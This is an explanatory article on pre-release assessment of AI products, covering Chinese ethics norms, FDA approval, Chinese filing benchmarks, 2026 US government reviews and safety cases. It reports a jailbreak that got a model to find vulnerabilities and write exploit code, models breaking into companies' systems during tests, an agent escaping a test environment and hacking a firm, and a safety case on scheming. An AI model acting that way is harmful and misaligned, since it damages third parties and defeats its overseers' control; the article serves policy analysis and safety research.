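# Assessing AI products and services before release, and training the people who build and run them in ethics

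## What is asked for before an AI product is released

A pre-release assessment is any examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) product before it is offered to the public or put to use. It may consist of tests, a written argument, a questionnaire or a committee's review, and often combines several of these. Governments and companies increasingly require one. Many also require the people who build and run AI products to learn what those products cannot do and whom they can hurt. There is little agreement on what an assessment should contain, who should carry it out, or what the training is for.

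In its section on the use of AI, the Chinese central government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) asks governments to strengthen "pre-use study and evaluations of AI products and services" and, in the same sentence, to promote "institutionalized training on AI ethics". It adds that "relevant personnel" should understand the technology's functions, limits and possible harms, and acquire the professional skills to match. The paper does not specify who should carry out the evaluations, what would count as passing, or who the relevant personnel are.

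Xinhua (2022), the state news agency, reported that Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, submitted the paper in Geneva on 16 November 2022. He did so at that year's Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms, such as landmines, that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The venue is odd for a paper on AI products and services whose recommendations never mention weapons, but the reason for it seems to be diplomatic. The ethics paper was the sequel to one on military AI that China had released in December 2021. The arms control department of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes the ethics paper in its list of positions, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*. In a later submission under the same treaty, China (2025) cited both papers as proposals for regulating military AI.

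### Where the wording comes from

The text came mostly from Chinese domestic policy. Pingjing Yang noted in *Ethical A.I. in China*, lecture slides made after the paper came out, that earlier Chinese documents already covered most of it. The most relevant one for the sentence on assessment is the Chinese central government's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, a code of six basic requirements and eighteen specific ones. A committee of experts under the science ministry issued the code on 25 September 2021. According to Yang, attendees at the committee's first meeting, in 2019, included professors of law and of technology, executives from the facial-recognition company Megvii and the online retailer JD.com, and a ministry official.

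China's position paper repeats whole phrases from the Norms. The emergency mechanisms and compensation for losses that it recommends to all governments come from Article 17, and the monitoring of product quality comes from Article 15. Its sentence on assessment comes from Article 18, which provides for "justifications and evaluations of AI products and services before use", with attention to the product's benefits and the rights of everyone it affects.

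The committee wrote the 2021 Norms for any person or organisation that manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. It placed Article 18 in the chapter on use, so the duty to examine a product beforehand fell on whoever was about to use it. The 2022 position paper instead calls on governments to "strengthen" this examination, which could mean legislation, subsidies or public statements.

The sentence's call for training has no such clear source. Article 22 of the Norms urges users to learn operation, maintenance and emergency response skills, and Article 3 includes a general call to improve "ethical literacy", but the committee did not oblige anyone to teach them. "Institutionalized" training demands more, because some organisation has to provide it. The most likely source is the Chinese central government's *Opinion on Strengthening Science and Technology Ethics Governance* (March 2022), a directive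 that, according to Yang's summary, includes education alongside supervision and review.

As Yang explained, the whole government system has to follow the Opinion when carrying out policy, but the Norms and the position paper are not binding. The Norms set no penalties, and under Article 24 ministries, companies and universities may write more specific rules. Shortly before the Norms appeared, the Berlin think tank MERICS described a large gap in China between broad ethical principles and the standards, laws and company procedures that would put them into practice. It added that the gap was not unique to China (*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*).

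### Lunzheng: showing that a plan is justified

The Chinese text of Article 18 in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), published by China's Ministry of Science and Technology, places two nouns side by side, *lunzheng* (论证) and *pinggu* (评估), and the English versions blur the distinction between them. *Pinggu*, which means evaluation, also appears in other articles, for risks and for product quality, each time next to a word for monitoring. *Lunzheng* appears only in Article 18, where it applies only to the period before use.

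*Lun* means to discuss or argue, and *zheng* means to prove. Together they form the ordinary Chinese word for an argument in logic, in which premises support a conclusion. Chinese officials and engineers also use *lunzheng* for the step required before work starts on a dam or a railway. Somebody sets out why the project is worth building, whether it can work and what the people in its way will lose, and others look for flaws in the reasoning. A *lunzheng* is therefore a reasoned demonstration that a plan is justified. The translator of the Norms chose "justifications". The position paper has "study" at the same point, very probably for the same word, but "study" is the weaker choice because a study need not reach a conclusion.

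An evaluation uses tests to measure what a system does, such as how many times in a thousand cases it gives the right answer. A *lunzheng* reaches a conclusion about what to do. A plan can be unjustified even when the measurements are flawless, perhaps because the testers measured the wrong thing or nobody considered a cheaper and safer alternative. Someone can also reason impeccably from figures that nobody checked. It therefore made sense for the committee to ask for both.

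### One product, four kinds of assessment

To illustrate the difference, suppose a company licenses a language model from another firm and uses it to build a chatbot for hospital emergency departments. Arriving patients type their symptoms into a tablet and answer a few follow-up questions. The chatbot then assigns each patient one of five levels of urgency. A triage nurse, who decides which patients see a doctor first, receives the level with a one-line reason for it and can change the level.

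The company is the developer, the organisation that builds an AI system or model (called a "provider" in EU law). The firm that trained the underlying language model is also a developer, so one product can have two. The one that deals with the hospital may know little about how the other trained its model. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The nurse is an operator, a person who runs or supervises an AI system or acts on its output. The patient, who has the most at stake, has none of these roles.

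These roles can overlap. A hospital that retrains the chatbot on its own records becomes a developer as well. But it helps to keep them apart. Article 2 of the Norms defines "use" as covering procurement, consumption and operation. The hospital procures the chatbot, the patient consumes it and the nurse operates it, so Article 18 gives all three the same duty of prior demonstration (*lunzheng*), even though a patient with chest pain will not carry one out.

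How might someone assess this chatbot before it goes into the waiting room?

The obvious first step is to test the chatbot on the symptoms of 2,000 past patients for whom senior doctors have agreed on the right level of urgency. It assigns the right level to 1,900 of them, or 95 per cent. That figure is of little use on its own, because the 100 errors might be almost all sprained ankles rated too high, or might include forty heart attacks rated too low. So the developer separately checks the 100 patients in the set who needed a doctor at once, and finds that the chatbot underrated 4 of them. The developer might also break the results down by age and language, and hire people to test the chatbot with confused, joking or misspelt complaints.

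Further testing of the chatbot won't settle whether 4 in 100 is good enough. For that, the developer or the hospital needs a written argument. A hospital might argue that the chatbot underrates four of every hundred emergencies, but a nurse looks at every patient within ten minutes and notices three of those four, so one in a hundred slips through. It might then conclude that patients will be safer with the chatbot, because nurses working without it now miss two in a hundred. Each step can be challenged. The past patients may have been younger than the ones this hospital sees. The figure for nurses working alone may come from a quiet month. Nurses may also come to trust the chatbot and notice only one of the four, in which case three slip through and the chatbot has made things worse, even though its test result is the same. Such an argument is *lunzheng* in the full sense, and engineers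 call one structured form of it, with evidence for every step, a safety case.

An impact questionnaire starts with the people the product may affect. Someone at the hospital answers a fixed list of questions. Can a patient who reads badly, or reads only Turkish, use the tablet? Can a patient decline it and talk to a person instead? (Article 19 of the Norms already includes a right not to use AI products.) Who can see what patients type, and for how long? What does the front desk do when the network fails? The result is an impact assessment, a structured written account of whom a planned use of AI could harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. Here, it might lead the hospital to keep one staffed desk open at all hours. The form's usefulness depends on the knowledge and candour of whoever fills it in.

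The hospital can also put the project before an ethics review committee, a panel of mixed expertise that approves, amends or refuses projects on ethical grounds. Its members might include an emergency doctor, a nurse, a lawyer, an engineer and a former patient. They would read the test results, the argument and the completed questionnaire, so this form of assessment usually relies on the others. The members add their own judgement and can raise matters that no form covers, such as whether the money would be better spent on a second triage nurse. They might approve the chatbot for daytime use for three months and then review it again.

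### Who assesses, and who needs training

In principle, almost anyone could carry out any of these. The developer has the model, the training data and knowledge of the failures it has already fixed, but it also wants to sell the product. The hospital knows its patients and how few nurses work at night, but it may employ nobody who can read a test report critically. A regulator has no stake in the sale, but it depends on the developer for much of its information. A private testing firm's independence falls between the developer's and the regulator's, because the developer may be paying it. A committee inside the hospital knows the wards, but its members also know the people whose project they would be refusing. A committee can also serve several hospitals from outside.

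Training is similarly hard to allocate, because "relevant personnel" covers people with very different jobs. The developer's engineers need to recognise when a technical choice affects how patients are treated. If the chatbot is trained on records from years in which nurses took some patients' pain less seriously than others', it will probably reproduce that bias, and an engineer who has never heard of the problem will not look for it. The hospital managers who buy the chatbot need to know what to ask about a figure like 95 per cent. Technicians need to know how to switch the chatbot off and what replaces it. Committee members need to understand the technology well enough to notice when an answer is evasive.

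The nurses matter most here, since the whole written argument depends on their catching three out of four misses. They have to know which complaints the chatbot handles badly. They also have to be willing to overrule it when the waiting room is full and its answer looks certain, which is harder to teach. The position paper puts what personnel should learn under the heading of ethics, but nearly everything it lists is product knowledge and professional skill. Whether such knowledge is ethics training or only a precondition for it depends on what one thinks the training is for. Patients will get no training. The most they can expect is what Article 16 of the Norms provides for, a clear notice that they are dealing with AI and of what it can and cannot do.

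### Six views and three questions

People who agree that somebody should examine the chatbot, and that somebody should learn its limits, still disagree about what matters most. Some want an outside body to approve or test the product before it goes on sale. Others want the developer, which knows the product best, to publish its own argument that the product is safe so that anyone can challenge it. Those who think that harm depends mainly on the setting want the organisation using the system to assess each use, so the same chatbot would be assessed separately for an emergency department and a travel clinic. Others want an ethics committee to review the project, an approach that ten Chinese government departments adopted in a trial guideline in April 2026 (Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026)). Advocates of training reply that procedures depend on the people who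 carry them out, so developers and operators must be competent before the product reaches anyone. Some doubt that anyone can learn enough in advance by any method, and would release the product in stages, first in one ward and then in one hospital, correcting it as it is used.

A hospital could follow several of these views at once, and many organisations do. The views differ on three questions of fact. The first is whether checks before release predict what happens afterwards. If they predict it poorly, an outside gatekeeper is checking at the wrong point, and release in stages looks much better. The second is whether a firm can be trusted to assess its own product. The worth of a developer's published case depends heavily on the answer. The third is whether training changes what people do, or only what they can repeat on the day of the course.

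## The view that an outside body should approve or test the product first

People who want an outside body to examine AI products usually have medicines in mind. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic that it had checked for flavour, appearance and smell but not toxicity. The solvent was poisonous, and more than a hundred people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring manufacturers to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe before selling it.

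The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed something similar for software in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He argued that complex algorithms resemble drugs in the ways that matter to a regulator, because experts often cannot explain how they produce their effects and an injured person may never discover that one was the cause. Courts act only after an injury and need somebody to prove what caused it, so Tutt expected lawsuits and prosecutions to deal poorly with harm from algorithms. He wanted a federal agency that would sort algorithms by how much harm they could do, restrict their use, and keep the dangerous ones off the market "until their safety and efficacy has been proven through evidence-based pre-market trials".

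U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, brought part of this idea to Congress in September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In practice, that means frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day. However, the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so developers could release a model after testing whatever the result.

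Some developers now want compulsory rules too. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", with common tests, independent assessment and clear rules for reporting incidents. His main reason was that AI already speeds up parts of the research that produces the next models, and he thought voluntary commitments could not keep up. He also questioned the legitimacy of a system in which "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks."

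RANE (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI said government access to its models before release should not become "the long-term default". By September, Lehane was endorsing state bills that the company had previously declined to support, and he attributed the shift to the recent jump in AI capabilities. He still did not ask for a licence. He wanted the duties to apply only to the few well-resourced frontier laboratories, and he did not say who could stop a release if the assessors objected to it.

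Supporters of outside examination disagree about how much power the examiner should have. Tutt's proposed agency could refuse a product, while Hawley and Blumenthal's proposed testers could only examine it and report. The power to refuse protects people even when the developer disagrees with the finding, but it also gives the approver far more power to misuse. Systems of both kinds now operate.

### Medical devices in the United States

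The nearest existing equivalent to Tutt's agency is the FDA itself, which regulates AI in medicine. Software that diagnoses or treats disease generally counts as a medical device in US law, with exceptions for some tools that only advise doctors. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices reach it by one of three routes.

The 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute, is by far the most common. The developer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, which the FDA calls the predicate. A new kind of device has no predicate, so if its risk is low or moderate, its developer uses the De Novo route and argues that the benefits outweigh the risks. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials.

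The submission describes what the device is for, who will use it and on which patients. For an AI device, reviewers also expect a description of the training and test data, evidence that the developer kept them separate, and results broken down by groups such as age and sex. Sometimes they want a study comparing how doctors perform with and without the software.

The FDA's 2018 decision on IDx-DR shows what outside approval involves. The program examines photographs of the retina from people with diabetes and decides, without a doctor reading the picture, whether to refer them to an eye specialist. Its developer tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where it correctly identified 87.4 per cent of those with more than mild eye disease and 89.5 per cent of those without. The FDA approved the program even though it missed about one in eight of the patients with more than mild disease.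 That decision was defensible because about half of Americans with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, so for many the alternative was no examination at all. The approval therefore rested on a reasoned case as well as on the test.

Two years later the FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, through the 510(k) route, with IDx-DR as its predicate. This saves everyone work, but reviewers now ask whether a product is about as good as its predecessor rather than whether it is good enough. Each product in a chain of predicates can differ slightly from the one before, and nobody has to revisit the original judgement. Manufacturers have had to recall some of the AI devices that the FDA allowed on the market.

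AI products also pose a problem that pills do not, because their developers keep changing them. If every retraining needed a new submission, developers would either be overwhelmed by paperwork or stop improving their products. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency's final guidance of December 2024 divides the plan into three parts. First, the developer lists the changes it intends to make. Second, it sets out a protocol that covers which data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how it will tell users. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

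Suppose the developer of a retina program wants it to work with a new camera. The developer's plan might specify a test on 1,000 fresh photographs and a minimum detection rate of 87 per cent. The developer could ship the retrained version without seeking approval again only if it met that rate. A change that gives the program a new purpose, such as detecting glaucoma, would normally fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

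This works because a device has an intended use, so the reviewer knows which patients to ask about and which error is worse. The triage chatbot from the hospital example has an intended use, and its developer could write such a file. The firm that trained the underlying language model could not, because people use that model for everything from writing poems to writing computer viruses. The comparison with drugs is therefore weaker for general-purpose models, which is why governments that want to examine them have had to pick a list of dangers to test for.

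### China's question banks

China has the longest such list in regular use. Its 2021 ethical norms are voluntary, but since August 2023 binding rules have required a security assessment and a filing before anyone offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which covers most public chatbots. The developer can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. It then submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, where officials test the model with their own questions. The regulator's central office makes the final decision.

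The current benchmark is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so a company may in theory ignore it, but a developer that wants its filing accepted has good reason to meet it. An annex lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers breaches of "core socialist values", from inciting subversion of the state to obscenity. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and inaccuracy in services where mistakes are dangerous, including medical information.

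The assessment consists largely of sampling:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
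| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row is meant to stop a developer from passing the refusal test with a model that declines to discuss anything touching on politics. The bank of questions that the model should answer has to include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a chatbot must be able to discuss these subjects acceptably.

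The system's numbers are public, but it is less strict than it looks. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000, and an insult counts the same as instructions for a bomb. A model can also pass by luck. One that would refuse 93 per cent of forbidden questions in the long run has about a one in ten chance of refusing at least 285 out of 300, which is enough to pass. And the developer usually writes the question bank itself, so it can train the model on similar questions. The main protection against this is the officials' own tests, which use unpublished questions.

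China's regulator can refuse a filing. Offering an AI service to the public without a completed filing is illegal, so a developer that is refused has to fix the model and try again. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

### The United States in 2026

The American government first promised not to require approval, but within weeks it was deciding which models people could use.

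President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Published in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before passing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

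Trump ruled out using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", though he probably had little choice. According to an analysis in Just Security, the order cites no statute that would allow compulsory approval, and the courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose it without one.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used another method, export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected defenders of computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on 12 June that barred every foreign national from both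 models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets round a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, several could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The government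 lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the danger look small. But the government could have rebutted its claim about the other models with a single example, and the directive gave no specifics. If the claim is right, the government withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people over something that competing products could also do, and left those alone.

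Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the order had stated that it would not require approval.

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that none of these steps amounts to a licence on its own but that together they do. This seems right, because a developer that has watched a rival lose its best product for nearly three weeks will treat the next request as an order.

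The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the start of August but did not publish it. Rozen (2026) reported its completion for Reuters in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, but the official gave no details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. Two days later, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would leave out cheaper models that anyone can download. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies took part and what legal authority the government relied on, as Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

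On 30 October the government refused to release any of its 30 records on the framework for reviewing AI models before release, but it had to supply an index of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) examines that index. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI laboratories, identify partners cleared to use a model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the framework was complete, so officials were vetting who could have early access while they were still writing the rules.

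Chinese developers can look up the pass mark in a public standard, while American developers know only what the NSA chooses to share about its threshold. There are decent reasons for some secrecy, since a published test of hacking ability would help hackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But those reasons apply to the test questions and hardly to what a developer must submit, how long the review takes or how to appeal.

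### The government testing institutes

Britain and the United States also have public bodies that test models but cannot block their release. The British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), followed within months and is part of the Commerce Department. Developers voluntarily give both bodies access to models before release.

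The institutes published the report on their first joint test in November 2024. It covered a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before. The testers examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and then attacked its safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks defeated those safeguards in most cases. The institutes could only describe the problem, whereas an FDA reviewer with a comparable finding could have held up the sale.

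The institutes' findings can still change a product, because the developer can repair the weaknesses they report to it, before or after release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the British institute reported that it had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that doing so was getting harder. For one kind of biological misuse, the time its experts needed rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart. The trend is partly due to developers' own research, and it is hard to say how much outside testing contributed.

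Testing was much heavier by the summer of 2026. Anthropic said that the US government, the British institute, private testers and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. The government still withdrew the model three days after launch. Later evidence suggests that the testers had not missed anything serious. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. It seems more likely that one part of the government did not act on what another part had learned.

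After the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government wider early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to lend technical staff to work beside the testers and to supply computing power for their tests. These promises are useful, but they also show how weak the testers' position is, since it is hard for testers to challenge a company when they rely on its permission, engineers and computers.

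Giving an outside body more power over a product's release also would not prevent harm that happens during the developer's own testing. In July 2026, as Rozen reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. An OpenAI agent had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To prevent such cases, the outside body would have to inspect the testing itself.

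### State laws on independent audits

While Congress has waited, some states have turned to private auditors. The Illinois law SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called it the first state law to do so. An annual audit differs from approval because a developer could release several models between audits. It helps before a release only indirectly, by giving a company a reason to keep its procedures in order and record what it did.

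An audit requirement does little good if anybody can call themselves an auditor. Lehane described two California bills that address this problem by focusing more on the assessors than on the products. Both had passed the legislature by 9 September 2026 and were on their way to Governor Newsom. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified, independent organisations to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence, transparency and accountability. An auditor's source of funding may matter as much as which body registers it.

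OpenAI supported both bills, but Lehane would rather have Congress require the assessments, because a federal law could set one standard for assessors' qualifications and for the security of what they see. The security concern has merit apart from a company's preference for one regulator over fifty. To test a frontier model properly, an assessor may need its weights or a version without safeguards, and each additional organisation that holds these is another place from which someone could steal them.

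This view has some support in Washington. In October, Johnson reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, had urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing.

### Expertise and political pressure

Critics of outside approval often agree that somebody should check the product but question who in government could do it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said in remarks reported by PYMNTS that Trump's officials had dismissed the risks and so had hired nobody to assess them. He said the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

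The Fable 5 episode supports him, but besides the shortage of staff, there was no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would have scored very low on added ability. An official with such a scale might still have acted, but would have had to explain why. The FDA had decades to develop its equivalents, and it could ask for trials on human volunteers, which have no good counterpart in hacking.

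The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies a related weakness in the June order. The NSA's director both helps set the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They have the security clearances and the technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. The federation concedes that the extra step would take time, which is a real drawback when the model under review could also help defenders find flaws before criminals do.

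The political objection is harder to answer. If a company cannot earn anything from a new model until officials approve it, those officials can ask for things unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that an administration could extract concessions this way and then use them to restrict speech. The left-leaning Center for American Progress has a similar fear. It imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner with early access to a new model before an election and refusing the Democrats, which nobody could detect as long as the list of partners is secret.

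Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Department of Defense for months, partly over limits on military use of its models. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* thought the withdrawal of its model was more about hurting an opponent than about the model. There is no proof of this. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and OpenAI was not in a comparable feud, which suggests that officials were also worried about hacking. But an unexplained decision against a company that the government is fighting in court will look like retaliation even if it isn't.

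China's filing system should trouble supporters of approval more than any other example. Political risks are the first group on its list, so testing for them is part of the system rather than a corruption of it. The same question banks, samples and pass marks work equally well for screening out bomb-making instructions and criticism of the government. A state that can refuse a chatbot for one kind of answer can refuse it for another, unless law and the courts stop it.

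Most American critics accept this and still want the government to have some power to stop a release. In its statement protesting its own treatment, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Those safeguards would make abuse visible and let a company appeal, but a judge would still need the independent assessors to determine whether a jailbreak is dangerous. The federation's plan supplies the assessors but leaves the final decision with the same agencies. The June order provides neither the safeguards nor the assessors, and an approver would need both to be competent and hard to pressure.

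## The view that the developer should argue its own case and publish it

An outside examiner gets most of its information about an AI model from the company that built it. Some people conclude from this that the company itself should write down why it thinks the product is safe enough to release, attach the evidence, and publish the document so that anyone can check it for mistakes.

The developer knows things that a visiting tester could hardly find out in a few weeks, such as which tests its engineers tried and dropped, and a page of test scores conveys little of this. Publishing the reasoning also gives critics more to examine. In the hospital example, they could question the assumptions about nurses as well as the chatbot's test score.

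Such a document is called a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie its conclusion to a given context of use. British law has required safety cases from the operators of offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator writes the case, and the regulator must accept it before production starts. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) urged AI companies to produce and share safety cases, and wanted governments to consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

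### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something, such as a test result, that establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

The hospital's argument for the triage chatbot, written out in these parts, might look like this:

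- Top claim: in this emergency department, by day, nurses using the chatbot miss no more emergencies than nurses do now.
- First sub-claim: the chatbot underrates at most 4 in every 100 emergencies. The evidence is the test on past patients.
- Second sub-claim: nurses notice at least three in four of those errors. The evidence is a month-long trial in which a doctor checked every patient.
- Third sub-claim: nurses working without the chatbot miss 2 emergencies in 100. The evidence is the hospital's own records.

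The argument that joins them is the same arithmetic as before, one missed emergency in a hundred against two.

The author then looks for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate a step in the argument if they were true. One serious doubt here is that the test included only 100 emergencies, and 4 errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate of almost 10 in 100. At that rate, even if nurses noticed three quarters of the errors, about 2.5 emergencies in 100 would be missed and the top claim would be false. The developer could address this doubt by testing the chatbot on 1,000 emergencies. If it underrated 40 of them, the true rate would very probably be below 6 in 100, and no more than 1.5 in 100 would be missed. If the developer cannot remove a doubt, it should record it in the document as a residual risk and explain why it finds that risk acceptable.

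The phrase "in this emergency department, by day" limits the case, because the same numbers would prove nothing about a night shift with half the nurses. The author should also state when the case lapses. One such condition would be if nurses came to notice fewer than half of the chatbot's errors, because more than 2 emergencies in 100 would then be missed. The hospital therefore has to keep measuring how many errors the nurses catch.

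A change to the underlying language model is another such condition. Lee and colleagues point out that the owner of a system built on another firm's model often cannot control updates to that model, which may come without notice. After such an update, the chatbot in the waiting room may differ from the one the developer tested.

They also explain why the method fits AI less well than aircraft. Engineers build an aircraft's controls to a specification and can list the ways a part might fail, whereas AI developers find out much of what a model can do only after training it. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, so the developer compares the system with whatever it replaces, which may never have been certified. In the triage case, for example, two missed emergencies in a hundred count as tolerable only because that is the current rate.

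### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. They claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, lacked the ability to cause severe harm in this way. This inability argument does not depend on what the model's goals are, which nobody can yet establish.

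The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. The second premise is fairly easy to meet, because the absence of either ability would be enough. The first is easier to challenge. If a model could cause severe harm without one of these abilities, showing that Gemini lacked it would not prove the conclusion.

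The researchers supported the first premise with other people's papers and a comparison with employees. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to match those humans to do the same. For the second premise, they ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that the model had not shown a worrying level of either.

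Barrett and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They worked from what DeepMind had published, except that DeepMind clarified the top claim for them at the start and commented on a draft at the end.

They praised the case for setting out its structure and including some of the reasons it might be wrong. But they could not assess the top claim as written, because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". They had to supply their own threshold, which was a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the model with tools, long-term memory and guardrails.

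The scope was just as loose. DeepMind had limited its case to "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Gmail. The danger differs greatly between the two. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is somewhat harsh if it was only research.

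The reviewers offered two accidents as evidence against the first premise, neither of which required stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

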